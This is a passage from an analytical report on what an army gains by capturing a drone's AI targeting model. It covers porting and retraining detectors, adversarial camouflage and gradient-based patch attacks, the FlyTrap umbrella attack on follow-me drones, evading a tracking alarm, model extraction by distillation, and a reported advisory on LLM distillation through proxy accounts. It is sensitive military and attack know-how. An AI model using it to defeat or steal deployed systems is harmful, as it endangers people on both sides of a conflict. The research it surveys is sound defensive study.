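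Cursor had more help. Its maker, Anysphere, built the coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the public learned of this only after an outside developer recognised the underlying model. But Willison quotes a Moonshot statement that Cursor used Kimi through another company's hosted platform, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor also did much of the training itself. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base model.

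These companies had an easier task than a captor would. A developer that publishes a model wants people to use it, and normally supplies instructions, recommended settings and code, along with weights in a format that common software can read. A captor gets only what was on the device. Companies can also choose among models. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers before settling on the ones they deployed, while an army has only the model on the drone that crashed. Size is less of a problem for the captor, because a drone's model has to be small enough to run on the drone. Published models vary more, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device.

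DoorDash also told investigators that it expected to need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but thought it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Downloading another set of weights takes minutes or hours, so the six months would presumably be spent changing and retesting software that depends on the old model's behavior. A weapon maker has to do the same work when it changes the model, the camera or the aircraft.

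### From a running model to a working weapon

A customer-service model receives text, which is the same on every computer, but a drone's detector receives images that depend on the camera's lens. Suppose a vehicle 6 metres long stands side-on, 300 metres away. A lens with a 40-degree field of view captures a strip about 218 metres wide at that distance, so the vehicle covers about 18 pixels of an image 640 pixels wide. A 90-degree lens captures 600 metres, so the same vehicle covers only about 6 pixels. A network trained on vehicles 18 pixels long will probably miss many that are 6 pixels long.

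The simplest remedy is to buy the camera that the captured drone used, or one with a similar lens and sensor. This is easy if the drone used an ordinary commercial camera, but harder if it used a costly thermal one, because a network trained on heat images cannot be expected to work on daylight images.

The software also has to convert a position in the picture into a direction in the world, and this conversion depends on the lens and on how the workshop mounted the camera. If a camera points one degree to the side of where the software assumes, the error at 300 metres is about 5 metres, nearly the length of the vehicle. Engineers correct for this by photographing a pattern of known size and measuring how the camera distorts or displaces it. Textbooks describe this procedure, called calibration, and free software carries it out. The captured drone's calibration values are of little use on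 another drone, even one with the same type of camera, but the copier can measure new ones.

The autopilot needs more adjustment. Its settings suit an aircraft of a certain weight and speed, and assume the detector reports results at a certain rate. At 25 metres a second, a drone that gets 25 results a second moves 1 metre between them. If the copied model produces only 5 results a second on a slower chip, the drone moves 5 metres between them, and software tuned for the faster rate may correct too late or too much. But much of this equipment is already widely shared. ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot that ZIR System builds on, has published message formats, and a company that sells targeting modules to several drone builders has to make them simple to connect.

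Navigation matters less for a short-range drone, because the pilot brings it close to the target. A long-range drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures needs pictures of the places where its captor wants to send it. The captor can copy the matching software but has to collect those pictures.

The maker used tests to choose many of the system's settings, such as how high a score counts as a target, how many frames must agree, and what the aircraft does when smoke hides the vehicle for two seconds. A captor who copies these settings benefits from those tests as long as everything else stays the same. A different camera or aircraft can make the settings wrong, and the captor then has to run new flight tests, as Tupolev did with the Tu-4.

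A cautious copier would copy the whole module, using the same computer, camera and software, and change as little as possible. That preserves the model's unusual layers, the preprocessing and the thresholds, so the remaining work is mostly connecting the module to a new aircraft. Tupolev also tried to stay close to the original, but his suppliers had to learn to make many of the parts. The copier of a drone module can order most of them if the original maker used commercial parts. But if the software checks that it is running on one particular computer, the copier also has to bypass that check.

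Small drones also have fewer parts that can interfere with one another. A drone with 30 main parts has 435 pairs of parts, while a modern fighter's 300,000 components form about 45 billion. Integration is therefore easier for a drone, but it still takes work, because the detector has to cope with rain, low sun and vehicles seen from odd angles. The number of parts doesn't reflect those difficulties.

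Testing is cheaper too. At the invented price of $2,000 per drone used earlier, a copier who crashes 50 drones has spent $100,000 and can change the settings between flights. A crash during the Tu-4's trials meant losing a bomber and perhaps its crew. According to CSIS, rivals in Ukraine already replicate drone hardware within weeks, so a few weeks or months seems a reasonable guess for fitting a working copy of a targeting module to a similar small drone.

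A model copied from a large weapon may not work in a rival's weapon, even if it runs on the rival's computers. A network that identifies aircraft from a fighter's radar, for example, was trained on signals shaped by that radar's antenna, frequencies and noise. An engineer could run the weights on a desktop computer, but a rival without a similar radar would have no suitable signals to give them. The rival would have to build the radar or retrain the network for its own.

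## Can the copier keep the model useful?

A copied model can get worse at its job even though its weights file doesn't wear out, because the vehicles, fields and weather in front of its camera change. Training fits the weights to one collection of pictures, and a network usually misses more when later pictures differ from that collection, a difference engineers call domain shift.

Networks are sensitive to changes in the pictures they are given because training keeps any cue that helps on the training pictures, even one that has little to do with vehicles. If nearly all the trucks in them are dark green and drive on roads, a white truck in a field may get a low score. A network can even respond to marks that aren't part of the scene. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, found that a detector meant to spot small drones in thermal video sometimes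 reported a drone where the picture showed only a character of the camera's on-screen text.

### Measured losses

The scores below are average precision, from 0 to 100. A detector scores high when it finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. Studies differ in how closely a detector's box must fit the object to count, so their scores are not comparable.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. It scored 86.6 on new photographs of bare vehicles and 56.8 on real camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most (to 54.1), followed by nets (60.4). Multi-spectral covers, which change the surface but mostly preserve the outline, lowered it least (75.4). The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, so the detector's main difficulty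 was telling similar types apart. A drone a kilometre away also has to notice the vehicle, which camouflage makes harder, but it seldom needs to know the exact type.

A new place and a new flying height can lower a detector's score by about as much. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained an infrared vehicle detector on three collections of drone pictures, mostly taken from 80 to 120 metres up. It scored 63.3 on new pictures from those collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar view, and 25.6 on a fifth, taken from 5 to 20 metres up. Some collections are harder than others, so the fairer comparison is with a detector that also trained on real infrared pictures from the new collection, which scored 67.5 on the fourth and 52.3 on the fifth. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered the score by about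 17 points on the fourth collection and 27 on the fifth.

The thermal tests are more relevant to a copier who cannot buy the original camera. Lenhard and colleagues used recordings in which two different cameras filmed the same drone flights. A detector trained on the first camera's pictures scored 61.4 on the second's, almost as good as one trained on the second camera itself (62.5). A detector trained on the second camera's pictures scored only 45.9 on the first's, a third lower than one trained on the first camera itself (69.0). The cameras also had different viewpoints and fields of view, so the sensor may not explain the whole loss. Changing the camera could make a copied model much worse or hardly affect it, and the copier has to test it to find out.

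The training pictures affected the network's test scores more than its design did. Seven versions of the network, from two generations and in several sizes, scored between 64.8 and 75.9 after training on the same pictures. A single version scored between 13.1 and 74.7 on the same test, depending on which of five collections of pictures it had trained on. A captor can read the design from the file but doesn't get the pictures.

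Bad weather also lowers scores. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compares detectors on identical computer-generated scenes in clear and bad weather. Every kind of bad weather made the detectors worse, mainly because they missed drones rather than raising false alarms. A copier may be slow to notice missed targets, since a screen without boxes looks the same whether the road is empty or the network has missed a truck.

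### Retraining in Ukraine

CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their targeting models on new footage to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but does not say exactly how often. Its most precise figure is for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their noise. Zvook needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and its engineers then update every station remotely. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War said that people still had to modify and retrain drones' AI models for new or complex surroundings.

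A model can also lose its purpose suddenly. In 2022 a Ukrainian team called Avengers trained models to recognise Russian equipment in footage from cameras along main roads. Then Russian forces withdrew from the north and stopped driving freely along most roads. The cameras and the models trained on their footage became much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone video, which showed vehicles at different angles and sizes.

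In June 2026 Russian trucks appeared with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a detector would need retraining on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the pattern and restart the cycle. Newer pictures already showed a truck with black-and-white swirls. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said it was continuously adapting but declined to give details. Humphreys was making a prediction, not reporting a measurement, but repainting trucks does look easier than collecting a new set of pictures.

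That second cost may be falling. Stein and colleagues used Qwen Image Edit, an openly available image-editing model, to add branches and nets to vehicle photographs they already had. They then retrained the detector on a set in which a quarter of the pictures were edited this way. Its score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering about 44 percent of the loss, and its score on bare vehicles hardly changed. The detector had not trained on any real photographs of camouflage. Even laying black bars across the pictures raised the score to 62.6, because it taught the detector to recognize partly hidden vehicles.

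The editing model could not draw multi-spectral covers convincingly, and the detector got slightly worse at them. Fourteen pairs of example pictures taught the editing model what the covers look like, and the detector then did better than before. A captor could use the same method if it has pictures to edit.

### The cost of an update

Fine-tuning a detector takes little computing. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that one fine-tuning run on an existing detector took about one to two hours on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. *RT-DETRv4* (2025) puts the full training schedule of a large real-time detector at 152 to 167 hours of processor time on RTX 3090s, which are Nvidia gaming cards. The ratio of about a hundred to one is only a rough guide, because the detectors and the processors differ. If both processors rent for $2 an hour, fine-tuning costs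 $2 to $4 and the full schedule a little over $300.

So a captured detector saves its captor at most a few hundred dollars of computing, much less than the price of a drone. A captured large language model saves tens of millions of dollars, though the further training can also be expensive, as it was for Cursor's coding model.

Existing weights can save much more on labelled pictures. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the smallest YOLO26 detector. Trained only on 50 hand-labelled aerial pictures, it scored about 30. Trained first on pictures labelled by software and then on the same 50, it scored 70.5. With 100 hand-labelled pictures, the two scores were about 32 and 86.8. The experiment ran on a gaming graphics card from 2017. Schools are large and not camouflaged, so an army would need more pictures than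 this, but a network that already finds roughly the right things needs far fewer than a blank one.

A captured detector could serve as that head start, but so could a public one. Stein and colleagues started from a detector that anyone can download. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) did the same, using only 8 or 24 real photographs of each type of vehicle, all collected from the web. The captured weights are therefore useful only to the extent that they improve on a public detector. They may improve on it a good deal if the maker trained them on thousands of blurred frames from the front, and very little if the maker used pictures from the internet, as ZIR System did.

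The captor also needs the file in a trainable form. If the file was compiled for one chip, the captor has to convert it back into an ordinary network. Any 8-bit weights have to become floating-point numbers, because training changes them in steps much smaller than 1/128. The maker's training code would help, but free software does the same job for a standard detector.

Trained staff are harder to replace than computing power. Someone has to choose which pictures to add, find wrong labels, and notice when an update has made the model better on pictures with nets but worse on pictures with snow. Noticing such changes requires a set of test pictures that the network has never trained on. The Avengers team built one for Ukraine, with the same tanks in different colours, hidden in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The captured drone does not carry such a set, so the captor has to make its own.

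Russia, the most likely captor of a Ukrainian model, is trying to train many more specialists. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the government wants 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022, and about fourteen times the computing capacity. A shortage of computing would hardly affect a team that updates a 3-megabyte detector on one graphics card, though it would hold back a country that wants to train large general models.

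### Labelled pictures

Labelling the pictures can cost far more than training on them. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) cites about 2,500 hours and $46,300 for labelling one well-known collection of driving scenes. That is more than a hundred times the roughly $300 cost of the full training schedule. The paper's own method uses large general-purpose models to draw the boxes instead, and the paper reports competitive results in many cases. It is less certain that those models could label a half-buried howitzer in grainy thermal video.

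Ukraine has far more video than labels. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects drone video from over 15,000 crews, had gathered 2 million hours since 2022. At one frame a second, that would be 7.2 billion frames. The dataset that Ukraine's defence ministry opens to arms makers has 5 million labelled frames and is constantly growing, according to the ministry's *Smart weapons*. The two collections are separate, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how little of the available video anyone has labelled.

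In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, began offering more than 500,000 hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train models on it to find aircraft, classify vehicles and recognise activity on the ground. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, said that such footage is valuable only once somebody has made it usable. He was selling that service and did not disclose where the footage came from, but the labelling prices support his claim.

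A captured drone comes with none of this. Most developers do not hold the ministry's data either, because they cannot copy it out of the platform where they train, a ministry official told UNITED24 Media. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that Ukraine has also opened its data to eligible allies, so more companies can use it, but more people might leak it.

But the captor has its own footage, because Russian drone crews film Ukrainian positions every day with their own cameras and from their usual heights. For finding Ukrainian vehicles, a few thousand of those frames with good labels could be more useful than the ministry's 5 million, which mostly show Russian equipment. Some labels also take little work to make. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) adapted detectors to a new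 region using artificial pictures and labels that said only whether a picture contained a vehicle. This raised the score by 4 to 23 percent over a detector trained only on the old region. CSIS finds that the Russian companies most successful with AI sell to both civilian and military customers, partly because they have more varied data and retrain constantly.

### A detector for the wrong army

A Ukrainian targeting model finds Russian vehicles. If Russia copies it, Russia owns a model that is good at finding Russian vehicles.

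How good it would be against Ukrainian ones depends on how similar the two armies look from the air. Suppose a share s of Ukrainian vehicles belong to types that the network learned from Russian examples. It finds a fraction a of those and a smaller fraction b of the rest:

share found = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Both armies use many Soviet-designed tanks and carriers, so s, the share of Ukrainian vehicles that resemble Russian ones, may be fairly high. As an invented example, suppose s is 60 percent, and the model finds 80 percent of those vehicles (a) and 30 percent of the rest (b). The copy then finds 48 + 12 = 60 percent of Ukrainian vehicles, while the original finds 80 percent of Russian ones. If Ukraine's vehicles were mostly Western and s were only 20 percent, the copy would find 40 percent.

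The copy also still detects its new owner's vehicles. With the first set of figures, a drone crossing an area with ten vehicles from each army would mark six Ukrainian vehicles and eight Russian ones. A pilot who chooses the target can ignore the Russian vehicles, but a drone that chooses for itself, as CSIS thinks the Russian V2U probably does, would attack its own side more often than the enemy. The captor could switch the targeting on only beyond the front line, but vehicles of both armies may be close together there.

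The detector may also detect Russian vehicles better for other reasons. RFE/RL notes that their forest-green paint and "Z" markings would be obvious cues for a targeting algorithm. A network that relies on the "Z" would do worse on an otherwise identical Ukrainian tank. This problem doesn't apply to the infantry, cars, minivans and trucks on ZIR's list, which look much the same on both sides.

So the captor would probably fine-tune the copy before using it to choose targets. It would replace the maker's examples with pictures of its own enemy, while keeping what the network has learned about picking small vehicles out of poor video. The software that follows a target the pilot has marked and the software that compares the ground with a map need much less change. The Tu-4, a copy of a captured bomber, could have bombed any city within range without a comparable change.

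### How long a copy is worth having

A copy gives its owner an advantage only until something better replaces the original, and the owner cannot use it until it works:

remaining advantage = time until the model is superseded − time to a working copy

The table applies this to an aircraft and a drone's detector. The figures are illustrations.

| | Aircraft | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Time until superseded | 15 years | 6 months |
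| Time to a working copy | 5 years | 2 weeks |
| Remaining advantage | 10 years | 5½ months |
| Share of useful life left | 67 percent | 92 percent |

Copying the aircraft gives a much longer advantage, but someone copying the detector misses less of the original's useful life and spends far less. The Tu-4 did worse than the hypothetical aircraft, since it took four years to enter service and the Soviet air force began replacing it five years later.

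Copying the model in two weeks assumes that the copier gets past the locks quickly and puts the whole module on a similar drone. CSIS reports that fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month, even with the maker's help. If extraction takes two months and fitting takes one, half of the six months is gone. Six months may also be an overestimate, since UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that new training data arrive daily and that a Ukrainian technology can go from idea to field test within weeks.

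A superseded model can still be useful, although the formula treats it as worthless. The detector that Stein and colleagues tested scored 56.8 even against camouflage it had never seen, and an army with nothing better might use it.

It is tempting to conclude that fast ageing protects the owner, because any stolen version will soon be out of date. The obvious reply is that the next version will also fly across the front line and come down there. Let L be the time between versions, and d the time from a version's release until the copier has it working, including the wait for a suitable wreck. The copier then holds the current version for this share of the time:

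share of time up to date = 1 − d / L

If the owner issues a new version every 26 weeks and the copier needs 2 weeks to copy it, the copier is up to date 92 percent of the time. If the owner issues one every 8 weeks and copying takes 6, the share is 25 percent. Once copying takes longer than the interval between versions, the copier is always at least one version behind. The owner's protection therefore depends on updating faster than the copier can copy. The computing for an update takes an hour or two, but collecting pictures, testing the result and loading it onto thousands of drones at the front take much longer. The copier's delay can also shrink after the first success, if the same flaw gives access to every later module.

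A targeting model and its copy mostly don't become outdated together, although both arguments assume they do. Stripes on Russian trucks make a Ukrainian detector worse but don't affect a Russian copy aimed at Ukrainian trucks. That copy gets worse when Ukraine changes its own nets and paint, or receives a vehicle the model has never seen. Ukraine's next version will probably handle Russian stripes better, which doesn't help a Russian drone find Ukrainian trucks. Capturing that version would help Russia with things both armies need, such as better tracking, winter landscapes or support for a new camera. To keep up with changes in Ukrainian targets, Russia needs its own labelled pictures, however many Ukrainian drones it captures.

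A general model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is as useful to the thief as to the owner, and it becomes outdated for both as competitors improve. In late 2026 the best models that anyone can download are some months behind the strongest closed ones, though the gap depends on the test. If the gap is six months for some task and the thief needs two weeks to get stolen weights running, the thief has an advantage for about five and a half months before a free download does as well. CSIS finds that Russian developers already build government and military applications on open models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek instead of training large ones from scratch.

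Stealing the next version is also harder with a general model. A drone maker keeps sending its latest detector over enemy territory, but the weights of a closed language model stay on its owner's servers, so the thief has to break in again or have kept access from the first theft.

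## What can an enemy learn from a captured model without copying it?

A Ukrainian detector finds Russian vehicles, so it is the wrong tool for a Russian drone, but Russian engineers can study it to learn how to hide their trucks. Armies usually take apart an enemy radar to learn how to jam it, not to build their own. This kind of study needs no factories or suppliers, so the obstacles that delayed the Soviet copy of the B-29 hardly matter. If the captured system is a neural network, the captor can also have a computer design the disguise.

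### Calculating what a detector will miss

An enemy with the weights can calculate a disguise instead of testing one camouflage net after another. The method comes from training, in which a program works out whether raising each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, a measure of the model's error. Engineers call this list of directions the gradient. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels of an image. The program works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the model's score for "truck", shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats.

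Tiny changes to many inputs can add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If someone moves every input up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the sum moves by about 0.01. If each change matches the sign of its weight, the sum moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as far. If the inputs are brightness values from 0 to 1, few people would notice a change of 0.01.

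An army can't edit the pixels in an enemy's camera, so it has to paint or print a pattern on the vehicle. To find the pattern, a program pastes candidates into many photographs, varies the light, distance and angle at random, and looks for the one that lowers the detector's score most on average.

Without the weights, an attacker could change one pixel value at a time and watch the score, but this is slow. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains 1,228,800 values, so at 25 answers a second, trying each once takes about 13.7 hours. That gives only one step of an attack that may need hundreds. Other methods need far fewer tries. Many attackers calculate a pattern that fools a stand-in, a similar model whose weights they do have, and hope that it also fools the target. When it does, researchers call this transfer.

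In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on models from Android apps. Attacks calculated on a stand-in model succeeded 10.23 percent of the time, while those calculated on the app's own model succeeded 89.03 percent of the time, with changes to the input a hundred times smaller.

The researchers first had to convert the models, because phone apps store them in a format that supports running a network but not calculating gradients, much like the compiled file on a drone. Existing tools converted only 16 of the 244 models. The researchers' own program fixed the mismatched layers and converted 92.6 percent of the models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of such attacks, concludes that compiling a model does not protect it once an attacker can calculate its gradients.

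How much the weights help an attacker depends on how good a stand-in model the attacker could find without them. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) tested 11 attack methods on 10 app models. With random stand-ins, the attacks succeeded 7 percent of the time on average. When the researchers first identified the public model that each developer had probably started from, success rose to 23 percent. A captor who can't read a drone's weights but guesses that its maker started from a YOLO detector could use that detector as a stand-in.

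Some stand-ins work much better than that. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed square patterns that hide the wearer from a detector. The patterns lower the detector's confidence, shift its boxes, and cause the step that removes duplicate boxes to remove good ones. They tested eight detectors, seven of them versions of YOLO, on a scale where 100 means the pattern has no effect. On one collection of photographs, the average score fell to about 10 when they had designed the pattern for the detector being tested, and to about 16 when they had designed it for another. For these detectors, an enemy with any of the public models would have done nearly as well as one with the target's own weights.

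Having the weights probably helps an enemy more when the owner has prepared the model to resist attack. *PBCAT* (2025) trained a detector on pictures that already contained patterns meant to fool it. Patterns designed on an ordinary detector then had almost no effect on it, and patterns calculated from its own weights worked better than those transferred from other detectors.

Most of these results come from patterns pasted digitally into photographs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites work showing that such gains can collapse in physical scenes. Yan and colleagues printed their patterns on squares 24 centimetres wide, but tested them only 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera. Through the same lens, a print would have to be 48 metres wide to look as large at 300 metres as theirs did at 1.5. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for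 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that patterns designed on low-resolution pictures usually perform poorly in high-resolution driving scenes.

When a vehicle covers 18 pixels of the drone's image, the detector cannot pick up any detail smaller than a pixel. A calculated pattern therefore has to be coarse to work at long range, more like ordinary camouflage. Any finer details become visible only as the drone closes in, and by then the software may already have locked on.

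### The umbrella that pulled drones in

A team at the University of California, Irvine, tested a printed pattern on flying drones and presented the results at a security conference in February 2026. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked drones that follow a person and stay a fixed distance away. Such a drone judges distance by the size of the box that its tracking network draws around the person. If the box shrinks, the drone concludes that the person is moving away and flies closer. The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas to make the network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. By their formula, the drone ends up at this distance:

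new distance = λ × r × starting distance

Here r is the length of the false box as a share of the umbrella's length, and λ is the umbrella's size divided by the person's. If the umbrella is as large as the person and the box shrinks to half the umbrella's length, a drone that started 12 metres away ends up 6 metres away.

The researchers designed their patterns with full knowledge of a tracking network. They argue that an attacker could get that knowledge by buying the same drone and reverse engineering it. On recorded video, the patterns succeeded 53.6 percent of the time on average, by a score that combines lenient and strict tests. Against a tracking network it wasn't designed for, the same kind of pattern succeeded only 4.0 percent of the time, while a simpler pattern, one version of which happened to look like a standing person, succeeded 13.1 percent of the time.

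Another umbrella, printed with a photograph of the person the drone was following, required no knowledge of the network. It scored 36.0 percent, but only 12.6 percent when both the person and the place were new. The calculated patterns scored 34.0 percent in new conditions, so knowing the network helped most when the attacker couldn't predict the scene.

In outdoor tests against known networks, the best patterns brought the drone to within half a metre of the umbrella every time. For safety, the researchers carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand. They also report pulling it within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but some of those trials started closer than that, so this result means little.

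The FlyTrap team then tried its umbrellas on three commercial drones without access to their software. Only the umbrella with a human-like shape, designed on a published tracking network, worked. It drew the DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 in six flights out of ten, and to within 6 in three. The two lighter drones, which follow at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights out of ten. FlyTrap therefore worked without the target's weights, but less reliably than with them, and the team had to try several umbrellas to find one that worked on these drones.

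An attacker who knows the drone's other software can also avoid its alarms. One published check raises an alarm when a tracked box no longer moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would. It detected the basic FlyTrap patterns 60.7 percent of the time, but only 2.8 percent after the researchers redesigned the patterns to evade it.

The FlyTrap attack draws a drone closer, so it would be little use against a strike drone, which is already trying to reach its target. A truck driver would want a pattern that moves the tracker's box off the truck. Xie and colleagues cite earlier attacks that misdirected trackers with television screens, paper and projectors, all of which are hard to use outdoors. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, a Military.com article, the Irvine experiments took about a year. A drone maker could replace its detector several times in a year, but a team starting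 from the published code should be faster.

### Questioning a locked device

A captor who can't break a drone's encryption may still be able to switch the drone on and have it process any images they choose, either by putting a screen in front of the camera or by sending video through the camera's cable. According to one Russian account, engineers ran a captured Hornet strike drone in simulation. A PIN like the one on the VGI-9 system would prevent this if the captor couldn't bypass it. A detector that starts only in real flight would also prevent it, unless the captor could imitate the signals of a flight.

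Engineers could photograph their own trucks at 10 distances, from 8 directions, under 5 kinds of cover and in 3 kinds of light, for a total of 1,200 pictures. Taking the pictures would take days, but a captured drone that handles 25 a second would process them in 48 seconds. The result would be a table showing, for example, that one kind of net hides a truck beyond 200 metres but not from directly above. Commanders could use the table immediately, and the engineers would not need to understand the network to produce it.

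Access to the running device also helps with calculated attacks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes a method that designs changes to pictures on several stand-ins, checks each result on the target and adjusts. Against one detector, changes designed on two stand-ins succeeded 27 percent of the time before any checking and 81 percent after an average of 8.5 queries. With five stand-ins, they succeeded at least 99 percent of the time against three detectors, with two or three queries each. These attacks changed pixels directly, so printed patterns would do worse. Still, Zhou and colleagues' 10 percent is too low an estimate for an enemy who can run the locked device.

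How much the captor learns from each picture depends on what the drone shows. If it shows a confidence score, the captor can see that a change to the camouflage net lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.55. If it only draws a box around the target, the captor can't tell whether a change helped until the box disappears.

The holder can also train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation. *HODA* (2021) distinguishes thieves who want a good model without paying to develop one from attackers who only want a stand-in on which to work out attacks to use against the original. Online services can limit how many questions a customer asks, but the holder of a captured drone faces no such limit and can put more than two million pictures a day through it.

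Published work on detectors suggests that a rough imitation takes little time or money. In *MEAOD* (2023), an imitation trained on 10,000 pictures reached more than 70 percent of the original detector's performance. If the original scored 60 for average precision, the imitation would score a little over 42. A drone could label 10,000 pictures in under seven minutes, and the training would cost a few dollars. Using a different architecture made the imitation only slightly worse. The quality of the pictures mattered most, and an army has plenty of suitable footage of its own vehicles.

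Such an imitation is a poor choice of weapon because it adds its own faults to those of the original. It is more promising as a stand-in for the original when designing camouflage, because it was trained on the original's answers.

### Imitation through online services

Competitors can also imitate the large language models that companies offer online. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens of answers from American models since at least late 2024.

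According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through resellers called "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. The companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and collected the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their final answers. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. An earlier White House memo made similar accusations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes its claim that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

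The agencies say that distillation made development much faster and training cheaper, but their summary gives no figures for either. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory is good evidence that large companies imitate models without having the weights, but weaker evidence of how much they gained.

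The agencies advise companies that run online services to look for accounts with unusual traffic, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators. A drone maker can do none of this once an enemy has captured the drone. However, an imitator learns much less from each of the drone's answers, because a detector returns a few boxes, while a chatbot's answer may contain a page of reasoning.

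### One file in every drone

All drones with the same software version carry the same weights, so a pattern that fools one should fool the others, allowing for differences in camera, angle and light. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) is named for this problem. Similarly, a blind spot in one radar is probably present in every radar of that type. But the radar's owner may need years to design, build and fit a better one, while a drone maker can fine-tune a detector in an hour or two once it has the training pictures.

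The new model still has to reach the drones. *FIRA*, a study of how to investigate drone crashes by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, puts typical radio links between drones and their ground stations at 0.25 to 5 megabits a second. At those speeds, a 3.2-megabyte (25.6-megabit) detector would take about 5 to 100 seconds to send, so the link is fast enough for a small model if nobody is jamming it. But most strike drones are kept in boxes with their batteries out until the day they fly, so they can't receive a new model by radio before then.

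Someone has to load the new model by hand. If unpacking a drone, connecting it, loading the file and checking the result takes 10 minutes, updating 5,000 drones takes about 833 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. Or the army can put the new model only in new drones and use up the old ones. At 250 flights a day, a stock of 5,000 lasts 20 days, during which the enemy's pattern still works on some of the drones overhead. These figures are invented, and there is little public evidence of how quickly either army updates drones already at the front. The clearest Ukrainian case of updating models in the field is Zvook, whose engineers update their microphone stations remotely, but those stations are fixed and stay connected.

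Some drones keep learning in flight, and FIRA's experiments concern these. Each drone's weights drift away from the version at its base, so a captured drone's weights are a less exact guide to the others. But learning in flight also gives the enemy another way to interfere. In one of the study's simulated missions, the enemy marks its tanks and the drone learns to follow tanks with that marking. When the enemy removes the marking, the drone loses its target.

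### Whether a new model keeps the old weakness

Replacing a model only helps if the old tricks stop working on the new one. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, studied this for networks that sort pictures into categories. They measured transfer like this:

transfer = inputs that fool both the old and the new model / inputs that fool the old model

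The researchers found that retraining on the same pictures, with different starting weights or with the pictures in a different order, produced a replacement so similar that attacks on the old model often worked on the new one. Changing the architecture doesn't reliably help either. Yan and colleagues' patterns, for example, carried over from one generation of YOLO to another.

Ding and colleagues' own method adds artificial pictures to the training set. The program finds a combination of features far from those of the real pictures, creates pictures that have it, and labels them as the category to be protected. Each version of the model gets a different combination, which moves the boundary between the categories in a different direction. The researchers trained 50 versions, attacked them using the leaked models, and chose the one that resisted best. Attacks transferred between versions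 at an average rate of 19 percent for a set of everyday objects, 13 percent for skin cancers and 2 percent for faces. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed, falling for example from 92.1 to 91.4 percent on the everyday objects.

Replacing a captured model with a new version protects the owner less as an enemy collects more versions. An attacker with seven versions of a model that recognizes everyday objects succeeded against the eighth 75.2 percent of the time. A filter that blocks pictures resembling attacks on earlier versions cut this to 22.5 percent. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan and Ding, 2022) proposed this filter, along with new versions based on randomly chosen artificial pictures, and reported that an owner could recover from 7 to 10 leaks. A later study found that the filter lost its effect as leaks accumulated, unless the owner also chose the artificial pictures carefully.

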